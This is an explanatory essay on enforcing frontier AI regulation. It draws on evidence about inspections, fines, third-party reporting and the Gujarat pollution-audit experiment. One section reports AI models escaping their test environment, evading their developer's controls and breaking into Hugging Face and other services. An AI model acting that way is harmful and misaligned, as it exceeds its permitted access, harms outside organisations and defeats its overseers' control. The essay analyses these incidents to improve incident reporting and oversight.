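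Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that weren't picked. Injuries fell 9.4% and their cost fell 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

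*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* used a comparison group matched on industry, region and size, because the researchers didn't have the list from which the inspectors had drawn their sample. The title is therefore slightly stronger than the design supports. For the same reason, the US Department of Labor's review treats the study as well-conducted but non-experimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate.

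The same three researchers later studied a proper lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used to select workplaces with high injury rates for inspection. The sample covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries than the others over the year of selection and the next three, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

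The effect may be somewhat larger than 3%, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the selected workplaces and later inspected about a quarter of those not selected. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that an inspection reduces serious injuries by 9% over five years. But the 3% estimate deserves considerable weight because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance. Inspections probably reduce injuries, by roughly 3% to 10%.

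That is a modest effect, but inspections cost OSHA only about $3,400 each. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces more carefully. Inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many as the best method they tried.

Inspections seem to reduce injuries more when they result in penalties. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) covered 43 studies and found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. Cam Mustard, president of the Canadian institute behind the review, concluded in EHS Today's *Study* (2016) that inspections resulting in penalties are "much more effective"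 than the mere possibility of an inspection.

Injuries might fall further at penalised workplaces even if the penalties themselves had no effect, because inspectors penalise workplaces with obvious hazards, where there is more to improve. The Cochrane review *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013) concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term. It called the effect of fines uncertain and rated the evidence as low or very low in quality.

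Mustard's conclusion also seems to conflict with the paper mill results, where a fine on one plant affected the others almost as much as the plant that was fined. This may be because a small factory might never hear about a penalty in the next town, while large mills under the same state agency usually hear about each other's fines. If so, AI developers are likely to respond more like the mills.

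The comparison with workplaces is also limited because AI developers may not have a fix available. An inspector can see an unguarded machine, and the owner can add a guard that afternoon, but a developer whose test for autonomy is inadequate may have no better test to use.

### Why do firms comply when fines are small?

*Regulatory dealing* (1999) describes a pattern that the economist Winston Harrington pointed out in 1988. The EPA rarely pursues the violations it observes, and when it does, the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying. Firms nevertheless comply much of the time, which the deterrence formula has trouble explaining.

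Harrington's own solution still assumes a rational firm, but one that deals with the regulator over many years. In this model, the regulator largely leaves firms with good records alone, while it inspects firms with bad records often and penalises them as heavily as the law allows. A violation today then brings years of closer scrutiny, so a firm may comply even when the immediate fine is trivial. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation, in which a regulator that seems weak could be tolerating some violations in exchange for better behaviour elsewhere.

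The puzzle may be smaller than Harrington thought. In Norway, minor environmental violations are common and regulators seldom punish them. Serious violations are rarer, and firms that commit them face a credible threat of harsh punishment. This pattern is roughly what Becker would have predicted, but averaging minor and serious violations together hides it.

Fines may also understate the consequences of getting caught. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012) reports that American companies paid $168 million in pollution fines in the 2011 fiscal year, but that enforcement also obliged them to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, more than a hundred times as much. Courts also sentenced managers to a combined 89 years in prison. The companies should have spent much of the $19 billion anyway, so it isn't all a penalty, but being forced to spend it meant that a firm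 couldn't pay the fine and carry on polluting. When bad publicity is included too, *F* seems much larger than the fine alone.

*Environmental enforcement and compliance*, a survey of research on pollution, safety and tax, concludes that inspections and sanctions have important effects but cannot fully explain how firms behave.

Harrington's mechanism could work on AI developers, which release several models a year and so deal with the same regulators repeatedly. But the regulator must be able to leave a company with a bad record noticeably worse off, and the company must care about its position several years from now. Even the higher maximum penalty that New York and Illinois set for repeat violations is too small to give regulators much leverage over a company with billions in revenue. And a developer that expects the next two years to determine who wins the market may not worry much about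 how often inspectors will visit in the fifth year.

An order to fix the problem is also a weaker deterrent for AI developers than for polluters, because a developer that has to run the missing tests after release has already had most of the benefit of releasing early. A polluter that has to install a filter loses what it would have saved in every future year by not having one.

### When a fine becomes a price

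A small fine can make compliance worse. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late.

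Late pickups at the six day-care centres that introduced a fine rose from an average of 8 a week each to about 16 while it was in force. The centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed high. It barely changed at the four centres that never had a fine.

The familiar explanation, reflected in the title "A Fine Is a Price", is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini develop a different explanation, based on information. The original contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often. The centre might even have excluded their child. The fine suggested that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and abolishing it didn't bring back the uncertainty.

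Other studies suggest that the result depends on the details. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, described similar situations to people in an online survey, who expected to be late less often with a fine. Their answers are weak evidence of how parents behave at real day-care centres. A better test comes from the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which started fining late parents in 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pickups across the town's 32 centres fell from about 159 a month to 96.

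Unlike the Israeli fine, the French one rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The town had also consulted parents before introducing it, and the centres could exclude a child as a last resort. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell which of these features mattered, or whether lateness would have fallen anyway. But the result fits Gneezy and Rustichini's suggestion that parents took the Israeli fine to be the worst that could happen, since French parents had no reason to think this of theirs. They never claimed that all fines backfire, and they note that a very large one would presumably have kept every parent on time.

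Day-care centres are weak evidence about corporations, because a company's lawyers are unlikely to feel guilty about a filing deadline. The point about information carries over better, because a company can also learn the worst case from a penalty cap. A developer reading SB 53 learns the maximum penalty for each violation and might budget for it.

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in relies on older laws and seeks an injunction as well as money, so the cap on fines in SB 53 doesn't limit what a reckless developer stands to lose. Uncertainty about how far those older laws reach may deter developers more than the cap does, at least until the courts settle the question.

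### Asking permission first

All of these penalties come after a company has broken a rule. A government can also require companies to get approval before they release a product, as drug regulators do.

A regulator may never discover that a company cut its testing from four weeks to two, but it can hardly miss the public launch of an unapproved model, so when launch requires approval, the probability of detection, *p*, is close to one. If the state can stop the launch, the penalty also no longer has to match the gain, because the developer in the example can't earn its $50 million by skipping the tests. Every week the developer spends producing poor evidence delays its own product.

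A permission system also puts the burden of proof on the developer when compliance is in doubt. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a challenger would have to show that OpenAI broke its framework, whereas under a permission system OpenAI would have had to satisfy the regulator before the release.

Requiring a regulator's approval has serious disadvantages. The regulator has to decide what counts as safe enough using the same immature tests that the companies have. Approval is likely to become slow, because an official may lose their job for approving a dangerous model but gets little blame for delaying a harmless one. Companies would also have a strong incentive to game whatever test the regulator chose.

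China comes closest to such a system for AI. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer the public a service that could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. This suggests that a government can make developers meet conditions before launch. However, it is poor evidence about severe risks, because the assessment concentrates on content, such as political or discriminatory output. The filing rules also had not led the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments to publish their promised frameworks by December 2025, so companies subject to prior approval may do little beyond what the approval requires.

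Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market. Such a demand could cost a company far more than $900 million but, unlike a permit requirement, it would come only after the public has had the model for a while.

These powers over release would not cover a model that a company uses only on its own computers. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during testing. To prevent that kind of harm, a regulator would have to require permission before large-scale internal use, or perhaps before training, when no public launch would reveal that a developer had gone ahead without it.

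## What must a regulator be able to see?

In the deterrence formula, *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and penalise a violation. Regulators usually try to raise it by inspecting more often, which is expensive. Tax authorities can raise it more cheaply by collecting the same figures from someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer or a bank, and comparing them with what the taxpayer reported. Economists call this third-party reporting, and it often seems to improve tax compliance more than a bigger penalty would.

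### Wages and cash in Denmark

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danes who filed income tax returns. The tax authorities thoroughly audited a random half and left the rest unaudited.

The audits showed that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that someone else had reported and on 37% of the income that no one else had reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so Danes as a whole hid only about 2%. It seems they were mostly unable to cheat rather than unwilling, the two explanations raised in the paper's title.

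The chance of detection differs between the two kinds of income. If an employer reports a salary of 400,000 kroner and the employee declares 300,000, a computer can find the mismatch without an inspector, but nobody else reports a plumber's cash earnings to the authority. Penalties probably don't explain the gap, since the same authority enforces the same tax law on both kinds of income. In the United States, much higher maximum penalties for hazardous waste reduced violations only modestly.

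The experiment assigned audits at random but not types of income, and small-business owners may differ from salaried workers in ways that affect their honesty. Auditors also miss cash that leaves no trace, which would make the true gap wider.

The following year, the authorities sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves of the sample. The letters raised self-reported income, and those that named a higher probability of an audit had a larger effect. An audit the year before also raised it substantially. So the threat of inspection did make Danes report more of the income they had room to hide, as Becker's theory predicts.

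In the United States, that response wears off. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, followed taxpayers whom the IRS picked for random audits between 2006 and 2009. Their tax payments rose substantially in the following years, but the effect was short-lived where no third party reported the income. Taxpayers whose income varied widely from year to year also soon went back to reporting as they had before, perhaps because the IRS can't easily tell a bad year from a false return. Audits had less effect on sophisticated taxpayers, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a frontier developer through occasional inspections.

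### Ecuador checks one line of the account

The Danish taxpayers were individuals, and most of them had little to misreport except their income. A company pays tax on its profit, so it can misreport its revenue, its costs or both. In 2011 Ecuador's tax authority began checking reported revenue on a large scale, and *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied how companies responded.

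The authority estimated each company's sales from sources such as customers' purchase records, card payments and customs data. It then emailed almost 8,000 companies that had declared less than its estimate and asked them to correct their returns.

Only 10% to 20% of the companies complied. Lost emails explained some of the failures but not most, and the authority had limited legal means to prosecute. Better information raises *p* only if the firms it exposes are then penalized. Because *p* can't exceed one, even perfect information wouldn't make SB 53's capped fine for a violation outweigh a gain of many millions. Europe's maximum fines are large enough that better information could make the expected fine outweigh such a gain.

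The Ecuadorian companies that did respond seem to have admitted roughly what they thought the authority could prove. When the email stated the authority's estimate of their revenue, they raised their reported revenue by 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between the two, and 36% of them matched the estimate exactly. After the first round of emails, which didn't include the estimate, companies raised their reported revenue by only 36 cents per dollar.

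They also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, so they paid hardly any more tax. The authority's sample email describes a company that declared $190,500 in revenue when the authority had counted $255,300. If that company had added the missing $64,800 and raised its costs by the typical amount, its taxable profit would have risen by only about $2,600. The business year was long over, so only the reported figures had changed.

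Costs were the obvious place for companies to move their misreporting, because outside reports can show that a number is too low but rarely that it is too high. If customers report buying $255,300 of goods from a company, it can't plausibly claim to have sold less. But if suppliers report selling it $100,000 of goods and it claims costs of $160,000, the other $60,000 may be real spending that nobody else reported. A company that wants to pay less tax needs to report low revenue and high costs, so the outside reports constrain only its revenue. Companies most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify.

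Some of these costs may have been genuine. Officials tended to audit companies whose profits looked small for their revenue, so a company that hid sales had a reason to leave out real costs too. In 26% of all filings, companies had reported lower costs than their suppliers' records implied. Once the authority made them admit the sales, they could report the costs too. But honest mistakes are unlikely to explain much of what happened, since 28% of the companies that got an email had originally declared no revenue.

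Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting depends on the authority's ability to audit what third parties don't report. They cite research on Philippine customs, where stricter enforcement against one way of avoiding duty led importers to use another.

### What outsiders know about an AI developer

Most of what an AI regulator would like to know is hard to check independently, like a plumber's cash income and unlike a salary, which the employer also reports to the tax authority. The table lists who besides the developer might be able to report this information.

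| What a regulator wants to know | Who else could report it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing a developer uses to train a model | Cloud providers | What the model can do, and anything trained in the developer's own data centres |
| Whether a model has attacked outside systems | Victims | Whose model it was |
| How a model behaves after release | Customers and independent researchers | Models that the company uses only internally |
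| How a model scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Outside evaluators, if the developer lets them in | Tests the developer runs alone, and versions it doesn't share |
| Incidents on the company's own computers | Almost nobody except employees | Most of them |
| Whether safeguards work from day to day | Outside evaluators, in part | What happens when they aren't there |

Cloud providers come closest to the role of an employer or a bank, because they already measure what they sell. SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach that total in about 29 days. A provider that rents out 100,000 chips for a month will notice, and could tell a regulator, before the developer says anything, that the developer may have passed the threshold.

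A cloud provider may not know whether its customer is training a new model or running an old one, and a developer can split the work among several providers. Some providers are also not independent of the developers they would report on. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, while Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. A cloud company might also lose a great deal by reporting its largest customer, whereas an employer gains little by helping a worker cheat on tax.

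California's legislature anticipated part of this problem. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must annually review which developers the law covers and aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

Even perfect data on computing would show only that a company had built a very large model. The company could still describe the model's dangers and its own precautions as it liked, and the revenue check in Ecuador had roughly the same limitation. An outside evaluator can check some of those descriptions if someone other than the developer controls what the evaluator sees and whether the results reach the regulator.

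### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for information about the test.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose that an autonomous AI system had got into some of its internal datasets and credentials, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had detected the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible, or whether that model was commercial or free for anyone to download. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the attackers as a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI said its security team had also noticed the activity internally. A week after that, it disclosed that the models had also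 got into four accounts on other services.

On 27 June, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools had already flagged suspicious activity by agents on the company's network, but staff on duty decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff may have had sensible reasons, but no regulator could ask about them.

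DIGITAL SME Alliance, a European association of small technology firms, says that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company responsible for it. Hugging Face's report is the main exception. The comparison with tax is weak here, because a bank's report is useful to a tax authority when it names the taxpayer, and Hugging Face couldn't supply a name. OpenAI could, from its own records. A regulator that received reports from victims and could also demand logs from developers might match the reports to the logs before victims or developers published anything.

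The incident also suggests that enforcement may depend heavily on the victim noticing the attack. California's attorney general opened an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI in November (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). If the agents had chosen a less watchful target, there might have been no investigation or lawsuit.

### Why California had no right to a report

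SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the state said the break-in didn't meet the law's threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI lost control of its models, but SB 53 counts that as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there were no reports of either. The damage was also far below the scale that the law calls catastrophic.

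The law's category for models that deceive their developer fits best, since the models certainly got around OpenAI's controls. The category excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception of its own staff, so a lawyer could dispute whether the exception applies. The state evidently wasn't persuaded that the incident met all the conditions.

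The gap was partly a political choice. *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis from the week the bill went to its final votes, lists the changes its backers had made to meet opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Another replaced public disclosure of developers' risk assessments of internal use with confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services.

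One good reason to keep a reporting threshold high is that an office that gets a report of every odd thing a model does in testing will soon stop reading them. But if developers only have to report after someone dies, the state has little chance to learn from near misses. In this case, those included a model defeating the same controls that would have to work in a more serious incident. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report that defends SB 53's approach, argues that California must still make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

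SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The same definition of a critical safety incident applies to both, so a report from Hugging Face wouldn't have met it either.

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose when their agents hack someone (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, such as breaching another organisation's security to reach confidential data. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the head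 of another AI company, who thinks the cost of such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

Whatever the motives behind it, the proposal addresses a real problem, since a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. It would help less with incidents like the alert of 27 June, which OpenAI's staff noticed but judged not serious enough to stop the test. To cover those, the law would have to require a report whenever a specified observable event occurs, such as a model reaching the open internet without permission, rather than let the developer decide what matters.

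### What the European Union learned from a blog post

European law seems to demand more, but the European Union didn't hear about the break-in through its own reporting system either. Brando Benifei, a lead European Parliament negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

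OpenAI may have been required to send the AI Office a report. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible was internal, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that nobody was sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems.

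GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was already on sale in Europe when it took part in the attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but future ones may not be. If only the unreleased model had escaped, OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting it. Release is an odd place to draw the line, because a developer's most capable and least understood models are usually the ones it hasn't released.

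Two other incidents that became public by September also involved problems with detection or reporting. In the first, outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI then filed an incident report with the EU. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the AI Office knew about the second incident, known as RubyGems, and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. The Act doesn't clearly define how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

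Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from a developer instead of waiting for reports and, where necessary, to get access to a model and evaluate it. These powers are equivalent to the expensive audit Ecuador would have needed to check companies' costs. In October the office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, where a regulator would otherwise have to rely mostly on what the developer says.

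Benifei told Euronews (2026) that the office should go further and run its own evaluations "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting". That requires people who can test frontier models, and the EU is adding 38 staff to the office, according to Fortune (2026). It has also opened channels for the public, companies that build on a developer's models, and whistleblowers to report suspected violations. California also protects whistleblowers, but SB 53 gives the state no comparable power to examine models itself. Its Office of Emergency Services has to rely mainly on companies' own summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

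## Who should check the company, and who should pay the checker?

The AI Office is hiring people who can test frontier models, but most regulators have few or none. A government short of experts can instead require a third-party audit, done by a body independent of both the company and the regulator. Illinois will require one every year from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. Legislators dropped that requirement before SB 53 passed. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, criticizes the law for having "no systematic way to verify compliance".

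An audit may not fix this, because the auditor usually works for the company it is checking. An auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing, credit rating and food safety certification all have this problem, and an experiment in western India measured how serious it can be.

### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute a lot. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

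On paper the scheme had sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed no report.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for a pollution audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to abolish the scheme, arguing that the regulator was ignoring the reports, and lost.

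Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants under a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
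2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but these back-checks came unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

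### What the back-checks found

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, where the auditors had no reason to expect it. This let them compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

Auditors under the old system seem to have invented many of their readings. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, they reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. When the engineering colleges measured the same pollutant, 59% of readings were over the limit and only 19% fell in that range. The colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. Auditors who were only protecting dirty clients would have had no reason to make clean ones look worse, so some were probably writing down an unremarkable number to save the cost of measuring.

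Across all the pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings were within the limit, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. The study uses this difference of 29 percentage points to measure false reports of compliance. Under the new system, the difference fell by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit, so the reform did not end false reporting.

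About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the estimate for air was too small and imprecise to distinguish from zero. The result depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

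The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which could cut a great deal and still be in violation. For example, one common measure of water pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, leaving the average plant far above the limit.

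The worst polluters also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants that were far over the limit. These penalties included cutting off a plant's water or electricity, which happened to about a tenth of the plants at least once in the year before the experiment. An AI developer would have less to fear from an honest audit under SB 53, because the law caps fines.

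### Why did the same auditors behave differently?

The new system appears to have made audit firms report more honestly, not just attracted more honest ones. Duflo and colleagues could check this because some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system, which suggests that firms were overlooking violations at some plants while reporting them at others.

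Under the old system, a plant could shop around for a favourable report and refuse to pay for any other kind. Auditors got more work if they were known to be lenient, and an auditor who had agreed the result beforehand could save money by taking no measurements. Under the new system, a lenient report earned the auditor nothing extra, the plant couldn't dismiss the auditor, and there was a one-in-five chance that somebody would repeat the reading.

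The higher fee probably doesn't explain the change by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an honest audit cost the auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the fee was only about 21,000 higher. And if the extra income had let audit firms do better work, they should have done it at the plants under the old system too.

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on who is qualified to audit AI companies. But Gujarat's auditors were already certified and had the right degrees, and they still had no reason to tell the truth.

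### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment can't show which changes mattered, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Testing each change separately and in every combination would have taken 16 groups, with only about 30 plants in each. Some of the changes may also be useless alone. A higher fee without back-checks could go to an auditor who still measures nothing. Back-checks would be weaker if plants still chose their auditors, since auditors known to be lenient would still win clients.

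There is some evidence on two of the four parts of the new system, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a reading back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised those readings could be checked too. Neither comparison was randomised, but they suggest that bonuses and back-checks each helped make the audits more accurate. There is no similar evidence for random assignment or central payment, although the theoretical case for both is strong.

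Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the package in January 2015. The regulator's new guidelines assign auditors at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, also lists a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors.

### Testing stations that compete for drivers

Gujarat's regulator had largely given up on the audits, but private inspectors in the United States face similar pressure. Many American drivers must have their car's exhaust tested and can choose a private garage to do it. They want their car to pass, even though other people breathe the exhaust.

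In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Nobody assigned competitors to stations at random, so other differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the result. But one would expect stations to lose those customers if drivers were punishing strictness.

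The researchers expected competition to do the most harm where the law restricts prices, because a station that can't attract drivers with a lower price can still attract them with an easier test. If that is right, fixing auditors' fees while letting companies choose their auditors could make auditors more lenient. This is another reason to think the Gujarat changes work better together.

These findings also complicate the usual plan for AI auditing, which is to bring more auditors into the market. More auditors would add expertise and shorten queues, but if they all depend on the same few developers for work, each developer will find it easier to replace a strict auditor.

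### How developers choose their evaluators now

Outside evaluators already test many frontier models, usually at the developer's invitation. In the United States, the developer can generally decide which evaluators to admit, which version of the model they test, how long they have and what they may publish. SB 53 gives outside assessors no right to access models, while Europe's AI Office can demand access for itself.

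Developers pay some evaluators under contract. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access. A developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back, much as a plant in Gujarat could hire another auditor.

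METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much an evaluator may need from the company it is checking. The investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR spent them on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. OpenAI could have made the investigation much harder by offering fewer credits or less access.

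METR still reached unflattering conclusions, finding that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack. An evaluator with other funders and a public reputation to protect is in a stronger position than a Gujarati audit firm that depends on fees, and a developer that suddenly dropped METR would attract attention. But this break-in had already made the news, and leniency would be harder to notice in a routine evaluation that nobody else repeats.

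### Laws and proposals for AI audits

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing. One of them, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

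The other law, SB 813, tells a state agency to designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out the crudest arrangement in Gujarat, where plants could pay for a particular answer. But a company can still hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor could lose money by being strict even if the contract doesn't penalise it.

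SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier, but it makes an audit that followed a recognised standard relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in lawsuits over harm caused by an AI system. Developers therefore have a reason to buy an audit and to prefer a favourable one. The main protection against lenient verifiers is that the agency must set up procedures for suspending or removing them, for example for misrepresentations in their reports. Gujarat's regulator could also suspend or remove auditors, but without back-checks it had little means of knowing which ones to remove.

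Two proposals from June 2026 would go further. The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would make large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. A federal centre would review the results and could revoke a verifier's licence or refer a developer to the Attorney General. Anthropic's framework would give evaluators a developer's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluators would publish their own review and could generally write what they liked, as long as they protected confidential information. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

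Judged by the four Gujarat changes, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Does pay depend on accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A central pool | Yes, 20% of readings | Yes, in the second year |
| Most AI evaluations today | The developer | The developer or the evaluator's own funders | Not routinely | No |
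| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No such duty described | No |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | No, but the state can remove a verifier | Only through the risk of removal |
| House draft | The developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | A federal centre reviews the reports | Only through the risk of losing the licence |
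| Anthropic's framework | The developer, from qualified evaluators | Possibly the government or a shared pool | No such duty described | No |

Only Anthropic's framework comes close to central payment, and every arrangement for AI leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. This is a little surprising, because assigning auditors at random costs almost nothing once several are qualified. Developers would presumably resist random assignment more than the other changes.

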